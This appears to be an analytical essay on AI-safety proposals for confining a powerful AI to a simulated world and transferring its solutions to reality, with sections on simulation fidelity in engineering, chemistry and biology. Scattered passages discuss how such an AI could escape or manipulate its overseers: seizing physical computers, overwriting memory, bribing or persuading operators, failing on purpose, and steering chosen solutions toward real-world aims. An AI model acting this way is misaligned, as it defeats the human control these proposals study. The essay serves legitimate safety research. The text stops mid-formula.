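# Solving a problem with a powerful AI in a simulated world and using the solution in the real one

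## The proposal: solve the problem in a simulation, then copy the solution

One way to get useful work from a powerful AI without letting it act on the real world is to give it a problem inside a simulation. People write a computable description of part of the world, including rules for how it changes, and give the AI a goal inside it, such as curing a simulated patient's cancer. When the run ends, they study what the AI did. If they understand it and think it would work in the real world, they try it on the real problem. Writers on AI safety have discussed versions of this idea since at least 2010, mostly on the web forum LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum.

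The proposal addresses the risk that an AI able to find a cure for cancer could also find ways of meeting its stated goal that nobody intended. If the AI is working on real patients, people discover the mistake when a patient dies. In a simulation, they can discover it, correct the goal and start again. However, a simulated cancer differs from a real one, perhaps in ways the simulation's builders do not know about, so a treatment that works every time in the simulation may have no effect on real patients.

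Robotics engineers have dealt with this trade-off for years, and one of their projects illustrates most of the vocabulary. Xue Bin Peng and colleagues wanted a robot to move like an animal. They began with a *simulation*, a computable description of the robot and the ground with rules for how both change. In it they trained a *policy*, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as how hard to push given the angles of the joints and the speed of the body. A policy is one kind of *solution*, which is anything people take out of a simulated run. Using the solution on the real problem is *transfer*. Whether transfer works depends on *fidelity*, which is how closely the simulation's behaviour matches reality in the respects that matter to the solution. A simulation for a walking robot needs realistic friction, for example, but not a realistic floor colour.

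Nobody knows the friction of a real floor exactly, so Peng and colleagues trained the policy under many different values and gave it a compressed description of the current values as an extra input. They then searched for a description that made the policy work on the real robot. This search required eight minutes of real-world data, according to the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of safety research. The people who proposed the same approach for powerful AI had harder problems in mind, where a failure would do more harm than damaging a robot.

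### Armstrong's sealed room

Stuart Armstrong, in *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* (2015), imagines an extremely detailed simulation of a sealed room. A human with advanced cancer lives in the room, which has enough food, drink, air and entertainment for a month. It also has a programmable set of surgical tools, equipment for mixing chemicals, a loudspeaker and whatever else seems necessary. The simulation specifies every object, and defined channels carry commands into the room and results out of it.

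Proposals for confining an AI usually start from a physical computer, which its keepers try to cut off from everything else. Armstrong draws the boundary elsewhere. He defines the AI's preferences so that they refer only to events in the abstract room, and for preferences of that kind there is no outside to reach. (Whether anyone can build an AI with such preferences is a hard question in its own right.)

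The AI then works towards the goal that the patient be alive and free of cancer at the end. People define this goal as well as they can, but the definition need not be rigorous. As a secondary task, the AI reports the results of its process. Armstrong expects the AI to kill the patient on the first attempt through some hole in the definition. For example, if the definition counted anyone with a beating heart as alive, a heart beating in an otherwise ruined body would satisfy it. The alignment literature calls this a perverse instantiation. People then look at what happened, tighten the definition, perhaps add tools to the room, and run the simulation again. He thinks that after a few rounds the AI is likely to produce something that meets the approximate requirements. People then study the process and the outcome to work out how the AI did it, and adapt the method to real patients. If the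 room lacks the detail for that, they can give the simulated patient other cancers and require a treatment that works on all of them.

Armstrong names three features that would make this work. Over-optimisation, meaning a search that pushes the stated goal past the point where it still matches what people want, stays inside the virtual world. People can detect it safely. They can also change the environment exactly as they please and rerun the experiment, which lets them tell which part of a treatment caused the result. Real medicine lacks this last feature most of all, since a doctor cannot restore a dead patient to last month's condition and change one thing. Repeated testing and revision also suits people, who in Armstrong's view are good at adapting and at understanding things after the fact, but bad at getting everything perfect ahead of time.

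Too many rounds make the results less reliable, though. Each time people reject a result and adjust the set-up, they select for results they approve of, and Armstrong considers human approval of an AI's actions unsafe to optimise. A treatment that passes after five rounds has probably passed because it works in the simulation, but one that passes after five thousand may have passed because it looks right to the people checking.

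All of this assumes a near-perfect simulation of a human being. Armstrong thinks that would take at least a whole-brain emulation, which is a computer copy of a brain detailed enough to behave as the original does. He offers a couple of suggestions for using inferior simulations, but calls the general issue "unsolved". Nobody can yet build the room he describes, so for now medicine would have to rely on an inferior simulation. Some other problems don't have this difficulty because they are close enough to abstract mathematics that people can specify them completely today.

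Readers of the post raised two lasting objections. One commenter pointed out that a simulated patient accurate enough to be useful might be conscious, in which case the simulation would amount to torture. Armstrong replied that he had not considered this, that the patient was just the first example he thought of, and that people could certainly find safer ones. The objection is strongest when the simulation is accurate enough for a cure to work on real patients, because the same accuracy may make the simulated patient's pain real.

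The other objection was that an AI with a fixed picture of the world can never invent anything. It could become very skilled with the scalpel it has, but anyone who can simulate a problem that well could give it to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm (a program that improves designs by random variation and selection) and do nearly as well. Others in the thread answered that fixed rules leave plenty of room for novelty, since human inventors have only ever had a handful of kinds of particle to work with. An AI in the simulated room could find a new drug molecule or build new tools out of the old ones, and the operators could add a machine shop to help. This answer seems right for any invention the simulation's rules permit, but the AI cannot exploit a rule that nobody wrote in. If a cancer depends on a mechanism that biologists have yet to discover, the AI won't find the drug that acts on it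 by searching the simulation. One commenter suggested pausing the simulation whenever it reaches a point where the science is uncertain, performing the real experiment, feeding the result back in and resuming. The AI would then be more like the planner for a real laboratory, because the room would no longer be sealed.

### How much of the world the solution depends on

The basic idea predates the sealed room. In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong suggested creating a virtual world that contained the problem to be solved, and giving the AI a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) defined in terms of that world. An objection soon came up in the thread that an AI with a purely virtual goal may still achieve more of it by taking control of physical computers.

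Later versions differ mainly in how much of reality the simulation has to copy, which at one extreme is nothing. The LessWrong post *What can go wrong with the following protocol for AI containment?* describes a world like that of an online fantasy game, in which a neural network of roughly human complexity controls each inhabitant. The land yields too little food, but the sea washes up pebbles marked with digits and signs. A row of pebbles that spells out a correct prime factorisation, such as 2x3=6, cracks open to reveal enough food to feed a village for a year, and longer factorisations hold more. Each reuse of a factorisation yields one per cent less food, so the inhabitants have good reason to look for a general method, and over the generations the numbers on the shore get longer. After perhaps a few million simulated years, the operators read the records, hoping to find a polynomial-time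 algorithm for factoring, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number's length.

The operators never talk to the inhabitants and read nothing until the simulated world has ended. Commenters objected that such a clever society might work out that it was in a simulation, and then fail on purpose or plant subtle errors in its method so that the operators would run it again for longer. The post's author responded by proposing a stricter version, in which a program deletes every record of the world except a solution that it has checked automatically. One critic agreed that this would work if the operators implemented it correctly, but only for problems whose answers an ordinary program can verify. Another complained that the inhabitants could learn nothing interesting about our world.

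That complaint also explains why the simulation can be so unrealistic. Seven times eleven is seventy-seven in any world, so a factoring method found among the pebbles would work just as well on a real computer, even though the shore, the food and the villagers aren't real.

For engineering problems, Alex Mennen's July 2018 post *Safely and usefully spectating on AIs optimizing over toy worlds* proposed a toy world with physics and materials similar enough to ours that a design that works there should also work here. People copy the AI's design and build it in the real world. If it fails, they look for the difference in physics that explains the failure, correct the toy world and try again. In Armstrong's sealed room, people mostly correct the goal after seeing what the AI did to the patient. Mennen adds a second loop, in which people use real failures to correct the simulation.

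A commenter found it hard to imagine a virtual world similar enough for this to work, even with some adjustment afterwards. Human designers, the commenter argued, rely on a lot of common sense that they couldn't put into words, and a virtual world won't include those constraints by default. Mennen replied that many engineering tasks need no more explicit physics than people already have. These points can both be true of the same object. The mechanics of a bridge truss are well known, and a simulation can contain all of them while omitting that a welder has to reach the joints and that rain collects in hollow sections. Such omissions are easy to fix once somebody notices them, and Mennen's second loop is one way to do that. It works less well when the trials are on people, which makes cancer a much harder test of the idea than factoring or bridges. A solution for cancer depends on biology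 that nobody has fully written down, and trials on patients are slow, few and dangerous.

### What people take out of the simulation

"Copy the solution" can mean several things, and a mismatch between the simulation and reality affects each differently. People might copy a *design*, such as a drug molecule or the blueprint of a device. They can synthesise the molecule and study it for years before giving it to a patient, and the molecule stays the same throughout. Or they might copy a *plan*, a sequence of steps. One of Armstrong's commenters imagined the AI showing surgeons exactly how to use an endoscopic cauteriser, a heated probe on a flexible tube, to cut off a tumour's blood supply without harming the tissue around it. People can read a plan line by line, but a plan fixed in advance doesn't account for a patient whose blood vessels run differently from the simulated patient's, so the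 surgeon would have to adapt it.

A policy does make such allowances, because it responds to whatever situation arises. It therefore keeps selecting actions after people have released it, including in situations that never came up in the simulation. One of Armstrong's suggestions for an inferior simulation is much like copying a policy. The AI would produce a limited subagent, a smaller program with capped memory and processing speed, and people would run it in a real environment approximately equivalent to the simulated room, stopping if anything seemed to get dangerous. He does not specify how close the match has to be.

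His other suggestion is the opposite, that the AI return a broad category of strategies that contains the best one. For example, "starve the tumour of blood" is a category that includes "cauterise this vessel at this point for this many seconds". The category is more likely to work despite the simulation's errors, because it does not depend on the exact position of a vessel. But people would still have to do most of the work, and the category might add little for a disease where the general strategies are already familiar and the difficulty is in the details.

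### Testing an AI in a simulation and then releasing it

People confuse this proposal with a similar practice, testing an AI in a simulation. The testers watch how the AI behaves and, if it behaves well, give it work in the real world. They don't use the solutions it finds in the simulation.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015, first circulated in 2014) works out one such test in mathematical detail. Its "decision support system" first learns a simulation of the real environment from observations. The learning program needs data on how the world responds to actions, but letting it act would be too dangerous, so many separate AI agents of roughly human level, which Hibbard assumes to be safe, act in its place. A proposed AI design then runs inside the learned simulation until a fixed end time, with a goal that refers only to the simulated world. The system repeats the run many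 times because each involves chance. People look at the runs only after they are all complete. They can zoom in and out as on a digital globe, move back and forth in time, and compute statistics on the future health and wealth of the simulated population. They wait because an AI that knew it had an audience might offer them a bribe, and an offer they read after the simulated world has ended can't help the AI.

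The simulations show the futures that the AI would steer towards, given what the system has learned about the world. Hibbard does not claim that they would predict the future accurately, but a designer who sees a dreadful future in them has good reason to reject the design.

A pleasant future in the display supports much less. Armstrong rejects outright the plan of testing an AI in a virtual world, checking that it behaves and then letting it affect the real one. He writes that the real world is very different from a stripped-down, controlled virtual world, and that "we cannot interpolate from one to the other". He does allow that virtual worlds could serve as a test bed for the various ways in which AIs misbehave. These positions are consistent, because a test can prove that an AI can go wrong but not that it won't go wrong elsewhere. An AI that behaves while people hold all the power has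 not been tested in a situation where they don't. A drug copied from the simulation could also fail in the real world, but chemists can take their time examining it, and it can't recognise that it is in a clinic and act differently.

Jacob Cannell is the most ambitious defender of simulated testing. His *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes small societies of brain-like AI agents that grow up, learn, cooperate and compete without realising that their world is artificial. Panels of human judges, who can also inspect the agents' thoughts, score how far each agent acts as the others would want it to. The scores never enter the simulation, so the agents cannot learn to aim for high ones. The most promising designs go on to a final test in which one agent wins decisive power over its world. It must either sacrifice its own life to revive and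 empower all the others, or sacrifice theirs to keep the power permanently. The operators can also take the losers out of the simulation and ask them which winner's world they would rather live in.

Cannell sees this as ordinary engineering, since nobody tests nuclear weapons in reality any more and car makers also test in simulation. But the weapons simulations rely on records of many real explosions, and no one has such records for AI systems that are more capable than people, which weakens the comparison.

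Cannell has a better answer to the charge that good behaviour in a simulation shows nothing about behaviour outside it. Developers would use the simulations to find an architecture and training method that reliably yield altruistic agents, then train new agents that way in the real world. Only the method has to transfer, so developers would not need to release the agents that passed the test, or even copy their memories. This weakens Armstrong's objection, because a method that has produced good agents across many simulated upbringings has a kind of track record that a single well-behaved agent lacks.

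This does not settle the objection. A critic debating Cannell observed that in most simulations the agent's mind is not part of the simulated world, and its code runs where the agent can neither see nor touch it. In reality the agent's mind is a physical object in a data centre, and a sufficiently capable agent can find it and change it. A training method that shaped behaviour well where such self-tampering was impossible has not been tested where it is possible. Cannell thought that an AI powerful enough to be worrying would adapt easily to the discovery, as people did who once believed that mind and matter were separate. That may be so, but the critic's doubt was about what the agent would do once it understood its new position. A more modest proposal, *transparency for generalizing alignment from toy models*, would transfer understanding rather than agents or methods as they stand. People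 would make optimisation procedures transparent and analyse them in toy environments, in the hope that what they learn also holds for the real world and for scaled-up systems.

Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, makes a statistical argument for testing alignment processes in his talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. He defines an alignment process as the code that people write to train an AI, as opposed to the trained AI. Evaluators would run that code from the beginning in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated actors. For each environment they would also write a small program that defines failure, which could be anything from unfair treatment to everyone's death. If they draw the environments at random from some distribution and the process does not fail, they can conclude that it will probably not fail on further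 draws from the same distribution.

If the process would fail in a fraction ε of the environments in the distribution, the chance that it passes in n independently drawn environments is (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1%, the chance of passing 300 runs is about 5%, so 300 runs without a failure are decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Getting the same assurance for a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs, each of which includes training an AI from scratch. Kalai concedes that the proposal is expensive as it stands.

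A bigger difficulty than cost is that the guarantee covers environments drawn from the distribution the evaluators wrote, and the real world was not drawn from it. Kalai acknowledges this and says the aim is a distribution from which the real world is a plausible sample. He argues that a broad range of simulations is still better than a single careful one, because an evaluator who gets the single one wrong has no guarantee at all. That seems correct for errors that differ between simulations, but not for errors that all of them share. If none of the 300 environments contains the computer the AI runs on, a process whose products misbehave only when they can reach that computer will pass all 300, and the calculated confidence will be as high as if the process were safe.

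## Choosing the problem and building the simulation

Whether a solution transfers to the real world depends mostly on how much of the problem people can write down, because a simulation contains only the rules and data its builders put into it. They can sometimes write down the whole problem in pure mathematics, and most of it in engineering with well-understood physics. They can write down much less in biology, and less still in tasks that depend on what people and institutions do.

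### Mathematics, where the formal problem is the real one

A proof that an AI finds inside a simulation is also valid outside it, just as the villagers' factoring method would work on a real computer. But one of the classic warnings about powerful AI involves a mathematical goal. In the version told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, an AI built to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing equipment for the task and kills the people who gave it the problem.

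In November 2026 an AI helped settle the hypothesis, with no such result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI, Claude. Nobody had sealed Claude in a simulated world, but people treated its work much as Armstrong recommends, by taking the finished proof and examining it.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. It holds that, apart from the negative even numbers, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of ½. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts vet. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several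 independent programs had checked the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest on three standard axioms.

The checks establish that the proof proves its formal statement, which leaves a person to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This requires reading about twenty lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statement clause by clause.

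Even experts can make mistakes when stating a problem formally. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built Mathlib's version of the zeta function. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so their version has an accidental one there. Loeffler's first statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude 1, as Artificial Wasteland recounts, and two other mathematicians pointed out the danger. If the accidental value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers, and an AI asked to settle it could have "disproved" the hypothesis in a few lines. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission was harmless, but the statement now excludes 1 anyway.

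A statement that is accidentally false has no proof, so someone trying to prove it will eventually notice. A true statement that is weaker than intended is worse, because its proof passes every check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, examines 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code the month before. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

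A person also has to read more when a problem needs new definitions. The zeta function was already in Mathlib, but the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, needed about 5,600 more lines of definitions, including those of the exceptional "sporadic" groups. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic ones carefully.

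### Engineering and the constraints nobody states

Designing a bridge, an antenna or an engine part is also a good candidate, because engineers can simulate these without modeling atoms. They take the stiffness and strength of steel from tests and apply long-proven beam equations. Mennen's reply to his critic, that people already know enough physics for many engineering tasks, applies to these problems.

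The critic was worried about the unspoken constraints that human designers follow, not about physics. These constraints keep designs usable and also make the search much smaller, because designers never consider most of the options they exclude. The critic argued that a person praised for thinking outside the box has broken one such constraint that turned out not to be useful. Most of the constraints are useful, though, and an AI in a simulation that lacks them can break all of them at once.

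Suppose people ask for the lightest bracket that will hold 200 kilograms, and the simulation perfectly models how metal bends and breaks. The AI might return a lattice of hair-thin struts. It would hold the load, but no foundry could cast it, no inspector could check inside it for cracks, and a little rust would ruin it. The builders can easily add a minimum thickness, a list of available processes and an allowance for corrosion, then run the simulation again, but they have no way of knowing how many more additions it needs.

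Mennen accepted that making the virtual world similar enough could be difficult and would probably limit its uses, but he thought people could still get something useful from it. For engineering, he seems to be right. Established engineering fields have already written down many constraints that might otherwise go unstated. They did this for other reasons, often after something collapsed, and the constraints are now in building codes, manufacturing tolerances and inspection standards. It is also easy to find out whether a bracket is bad by making one and hanging a weight on it. The critic's argument is stronger for new kinds of device, which have no codes yet.

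### Why people cannot simulate everything from the laws of physics

Even a simulation that starts from the fundamental laws usually has to leave something out. The Schrödinger equation governs nearly all of chemistry, but computers can solve it exactly only for very small systems.

Electrons repel one another, so a computer cannot treat them one at a time. On a coarse grid with 10 points along each axis, or 1,000 points in all, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, one for each place it could be. Describing two takes a number for every pair of places, which is 1,000², and describing N electrons takes 1,000ᴺ. A water molecule has 10 electrons, so describing them takes 10³⁰ numbers. Aspirin has 94, which take 10²⁸² numbers, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

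Chemists use a more compact description. They choose a set of M orbitals (states that a single electron can occupy) and count the ways of distributing n electrons among them. That number is M!/(n!(M − n)!), which still grows very quickly. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest calculation of this kind, for a single magnesium atom with 12 electrons and 100 orbitals, which gives about 10¹⁵ arrangements. The calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer, even though a new compression method had cut the memory for the main data from 112 petabytes to 457 terabytes.

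Simulating two magnesium atoms in the same detail would involve 24 electrons in 200 orbitals, which can be arranged in about 6 × 10³⁰ ways. Better hardware helps little when the number of arrangements grows this fast. A computer a thousand times as powerful could handle at most three more electrons, if the number of orbitals stayed at 100.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The computation needed for coupled-cluster theory, a family of very accurate methods, grows as the sixth or seventh power of the system's size, according to *Derivative Informed Learning of Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (2026). Doubling the size of a molecule then multiplies the computation by 64 or 128. For *density functional theory*, the usual choice for larger systems, the computation grows as the cube, so doubling the size multiplies it by eight.

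Density functional theory needs so little computation because it replaces the list of arrangements with the electron density, which is how much electron there is at each point in space. In principle, the density is enough to determine a molecule's lowest energy. The total energy is a sum of terms that a computer can calculate and one more, the exchange-correlation functional, which captures the subtler quantum effects of the electrons on one another. Nobody knows the exact form of this functional, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximations, often by looking up which one did best on similar molecules.

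The approximation makes predictions unreliable. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy needed to predict experiments at about 1 kilocalorie per mole for reactions that make or break chemical bonds, and the usual approximations are often less accurate than that. At room temperature, an error of that size changes a predicted equilibrium constant by a factor of about five. As a result, researchers who search for new molecules and materials by computer test too many candidates in the laboratory, and a large fraction fail.

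Luise and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the missing term, using about 400,000 energy differences from more accurate methods. On a standard collection of tests, its weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The best conventional functional they compared has an error of 3.2, and its computing time grows faster with the size of the molecule. For 183 small molecules like those in the training data, the network's average error in the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms is 0.92, which meets the target. The full test includes 17 more molecules, with a kind of electronic structure that the training data lacked, and they raise the average to 1.23. That implies an average error of about 4.6 on those 17, enough to make a predicted equilibrium constant wrong by a factor of more than 2,000.

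Other groups are working on such cases. In *Expander attention as exchange-correlation*, Alaa El-Din, v. Strachwitz and Vinko (2026) aim to reduce the computation required by learned functionals that can handle strongly correlated systems, in which each electron's behaviour depends heavily on the others. *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (2025) reports that neural networks applied directly to the Schrödinger equation have also become more accurate than the 1-kilocalorie target. These methods are improving quickly, but the progress is on single molecules.

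To simulate larger systems, researchers leave out the electrons and train a neural network, called a learned potential, to predict the forces on atoms directly from their positions. *UBio-MolFM* (2026) describes one for biological molecules that handles 100,000 atoms at close to the accuracy of density functional theory. A human cell has something like 10¹⁴ atoms, a billion times as many. Simulating long periods is as hard, because each step typically covers about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). The month that Armstrong's patient spends in the sealed room would take more than 10²¹ steps.

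### Biology, and joining two levels of description

A further problem in biology is that nobody knows all the rules. Researchers made the bacterium JCVI-syn3.0, which is about as simple as living things get, by stripping a natural genome down to 473 genes that it needs to live and grow. According to *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells*, 17% of that genome consists of genes with no assigned functional category. Nobody can write an accurate rule for a gene without knowing what it does.

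Simulations of such cells therefore leave a lot out. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a simulation of JCVI-Syn3A, a close relative. To reduce the computation needed, the simulation's builders gave the cell half its real diameter, and so about an eighth of its volume. They also included only the small molecules that already had parameters.

Omissions can also settle a simulation's result in advance. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* criticises two earlier simulations that contained DNA, ribosomes (the structures that make proteins) and a simplified fluid, but not the cell's many other proteins or any electrical forces. The builders placed the ribosomes where experiments had found them and then fitted the chromosome into the remaining space. The chromosome spread throughout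 the cell, as it does in the real organism, but the remaining space allowed no other arrangement. An AI trying to change that arrangement could not learn its cause from these simulations.

Armstrong gets around the problem of scale by describing different parts of the world at different levels and joining them with what he calls bridging laws. For an epidemic, one level might consist of cells and the other of whole people who meet and infect one another. One bridging law specifies what happens in a person's cells when that person catches the disease. Another changes the person's state to dead when enough cells collapse. Nobody has to derive social interactions from chemistry, and the AI can still look for a treatment that acts on cells and see its effect on the epidemic.

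The method is weakest at the bridging laws, which have to carry everything that matters from one level to the other. Suppose an AI finds a drug that stops people feeling ill but leaves them infectious. Real patients would get out of bed and go to work, and the disease would spread faster. If the bridging laws carry only deaths from the cell level to the population level, the simulated patients will behave as they did before, and the drug will wrongly look excellent even if both levels are accurate.

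### Hand-written and learned rules

Builders can write a simulation's rules by hand or train a network to imitate recorded behaviour, which gives a *learned simulator*. With hand-written rules, people can read what the simulation contains and often work out what it lacks. A well-tested law also tends to hold in untried conditions, so beam equations work for bridges of shapes that no one has built.

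A learned simulator can include regularities that nobody has managed to state. If its training data came from real factories, it might reflect the fact that hair-thin struts don't get made, even if nobody wrote that down. This partly answers Mennen's critic, but the simulator has learned only from what the data cover. Scott Jeen, who worked on controlling buildings and other systems for which no cheap simulator exists, writes in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that learned simulators are only ever approximately correct and "can be pathologically incorrect" outside their training data.

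*Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a small, concrete example. When researchers applied general-purpose learned potentials to an unfamiliar system, the bonds between oxygen and hydrogen came out too soft, so their lengths varied too widely. The researchers attribute this to extrapolation. Retraining once on corrected examples from the biased run was not enough, because that run had not produced the right arrangements of atoms. They had to retrain, run the simulation again and retrain on the new arrangements.

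A learned simulator would be more useful if it came with estimates of its own errors. Many methods estimate how far a learned potential differs from the calculations it imitates, but those calculations are approximations too. *Errors that matter* (2026) calibrates the error estimates against experiments. People developing a treatment or a device need to know how far the simulator's predictions may differ from experimental results.

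Jeen sets out two opposing hypotheses about how accurate learned simulators can become. The "big world" hypothesis is that the world will always be too large and complex for anyone to simulate accurately. Under the "platonic representation" hypothesis, neural networks will continue to converge on a shared statistical model of reality. This convergence would help the proposal, but networks trained on the same kinds of records could make similar predictions about ordinary events and still all be wrong about a treatment that nobody has ever tried.

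### People, institutions and the chip factory

A drug molecule has the same structure whatever patients think of it, but a new tax works differently once people start to avoid it, and differently again if they hear that an AI designed it. A simulation of the tax would have to predict those reactions. For problems of this kind, builders would therefore have to include human-like minds, which Armstrong most wants them to leave out, partly because the AI might have a reason to manipulate them.

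It is unclear whether the remaining problems are worth solving. In one LessWrong discussion, a sceptic said that an AI that answers only formal questions, with no knowledge of an external world, sounds more like a theorem prover than a strong AI. It couldn't translate a book into Finnish well enough for a native speaker to enjoy it. The reply was that an AI in a simulated universe can be just as intelligent as one in the real world. That is true, but even a very intelligent AI can't know Finnish if it has never been exposed to the language.

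A later debate used computer chips as an example. One participant thought that a powerful AI could safely work on technology if it learned nothing about people and politics, and that this would reduce its performance only slightly. The background to the debate was a strict rule from a researcher known as davidad. The rule would let the AI learn only things that would be equally likely in a universe where octopus-like creatures had built it and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an outdated picture of the atom.

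The critic said that to design faster processors, the AI would need detailed knowledge of how existing factories and compilers work and which tools are available, and an English description of what counts as a working chip. Without restrictions, a general AI could also design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The critic thought the tasks that would be exactly the same under other laws of physics were "a few extremely narrow slices at best". The other participant conceded that this might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments to find out how much a restricted AI could do.

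The critic is right about davidad's rule, which would exclude even the design of a transistor, since that depends on how real silicon behaves. But Mennen's version does not need such a strict rule. He wants the toy world to have physics like ours, but it can leave out people and their computers. An AI in such a world could still design a transistor, improve an etching process or arrange a billion components to keep the wires short. People would have to handle the land, the suppliers and the permits. Those account for much of the time needed to build a factory, so a company that let its AI do the whole job would have a real advantage over one that used its AI only in simulations.

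Most large problems, like the chip factory, have some parts that suit a simulation and others that don't, so it makes more sense to apply the following tests to each part than to the whole problem.

- *Do people know the rules, and can a computer follow them at the scale required?* Chemistry passes the first half of this test and, for anything as large as a cell, fails the second. Even the simplest bacterium fails the first half.
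- *Can people check the result without relying on the simulation?* A proof checker can do this for a theorem, and a load test can do it for a bracket. For a plan to reform a country's courts, there is no comparable test short of carrying it out.
- *How long does the solution have to work?* In many systems small errors grow. An error that grows by 1% at each step is about 20,000 times as large after 1,000 steps, so a part that does its job in a second is a better candidate than a policy meant to last for fifty years.
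- *How much does the outcome depend on people's reactions?* Arranging components on a chip involves almost none. A vaccine involves more than its chemistry suggests, because its effect on an epidemic depends on how many people agree to take it.

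## Giving the AI a goal that concerns only the simulation

An AI that cares only about the simulated patient has no reason to use its solution to influence the people who will study it and may build it. But if the AI also wants something in the real world, the solution is a good way to get it. Suppose a million variants of a treatment cure the simulated patient equally well. The AI could pick one that serves its other goal, such as a treatment that real doctors can give only with the AI's continued help. All the variants get the same score, so the score can't reveal why the AI chose that one.

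In *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!*, Armstrong proposes ensuring that the AI has no preferences about the real world, so that it has no motive to plant tricks for people who look closely at its work. This includes preferences about future versions of itself, because an AI that cared how its successors did on the same problem could use its output to persuade people to make the next run easier. Armstrong mentions in passing several possible remedies, such as resetting the AI between runs or making it discount later rewards steeply.

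### Two descriptions of the same program

People can describe an AI working on a simulation in two ways, which lead to different expectations about what it will do. In one description, the AI is a physical machine trying to change the state of a computer. Its goal is for the memory cells that record the patient's health to hold certain values at the end. It could achieve this by designing a treatment, but also by overwriting the cells or persuading an operator to overwrite them. More computing power would help with any of these, so the machine has a reason to acquire more.

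Mennen prefers the other description, in which the AI is an abstract process acting on a second abstract process, the toy world. The starting state and the rules determine everything that happens in the toy world, as the definition of pi determines its digits. Tampering with a computer that is calculating pi can change the printout but not pi. Likewise, an AI whose goal concerns the abstract toy world gains nothing by overwriting the computer's memory.

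A commenter on Mennen's post thought this AI would still seek more computing power. Without altering the toy world, it could use extra processors to think harder about what to do there. Preventing this would require an AI whose goal is to compute what it would do without any modification or additional power, which the commenter thought would be very hard to build.

Mennen replied that the AI's thinking is part of the abstract process too. The AI runs on idealised hardware within a mathematical structure that contains no human world with spare processors. The AI might manipulate the people watching into running a similar AI on a bigger computer, but that would be a different process, and the original would have wasted some of its limited computation on the attempt. The commenter at first found this fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. A second explanation made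 the idea seem clearer, though the commenter wasn't sure which beliefs had changed.

Mennen's reply is correct for an AI that compares its options only by their consequences under the toy world's rules. Chess programs work like this, and they never try to distract their opponents because no sequence of legal moves includes a distraction. But the abstract description fits every program, including one that is planning to take over a data centre, so people can't use it to tell which kind of AI they have built. That depends on how the AI evaluates its options. If it uses a broader picture of the world, learned from experience, that picture may include the data centre.

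Armstrong's readers had disagreed about this three years earlier. One pointed out that winning an online shooting game is an entirely virtual goal, yet an AI could pursue it by finding out the other players' real names and unnerving them over the chat. Another answered that Armstrong's AI would take its picture of the world as given and only plan within it, as many planning algorithms do. A third had no objection to running an ordinary solver on the simulated room, but didn't think that counted as a self-improving AI. If the AI could learn, this reader argued, someone would have to prove that it would never form a picture of the world that extended beyond the room. The third reader seems to have identified the real difficulty. Engineers know how to build programs whose goals stay inside a formal problem, but not how to guarantee this for an AI that keeps revising its understanding of where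 it is.

The abstract description also assumes that the computer does exactly what the program specifies. Another of Mennen's commenters doubted this. Quantum cryptography is perfectly secure in theory, but early systems leaked information because they sent several particles where the theory assumed one. Mennen worried less about information leaking out, since that happens anyway when people read the result and the AI has no incentive to exploit it. He worried more about outside influence leaking in, and suggested heavy use of error detection and correction.

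Bennett (2023) objects to treating software as separate from hardware. He calls this "computational dualism", after the division of mind from matter, and argues that the behaviour of software depends on the hardware that interprets it. He is criticising claims about how a theoretical superintelligent program would perform. The objection seems manageable for Mennen's purposes, since engineers design digital computers so that a given program produces the same result on any of them. But it makes Mennen's conclusion conditional, because a real run matches the abstract process only while the hardware works as specified.

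### An AI that stops when it suspects outside influence

In 2016 Armstrong proposed giving the AI itself a reason to stop when that condition fails. He started from the observation that descriptions of the physical world are always incomplete, but a description of a simulation can be exactly true inside the simulation. His AI exists within the simulated world and knows all its rules, including the ones that govern the AI. It considers two hypotheses:

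- H1: the simulation runs exactly as specified.
- H2: random bits in the simulation are sometimes flipped.

The AI also has a button that sends a signal to the people outside and ends the simulation, AI included. It tries to maximise

u* = rᵀ((u|H1) + (2|H2)).

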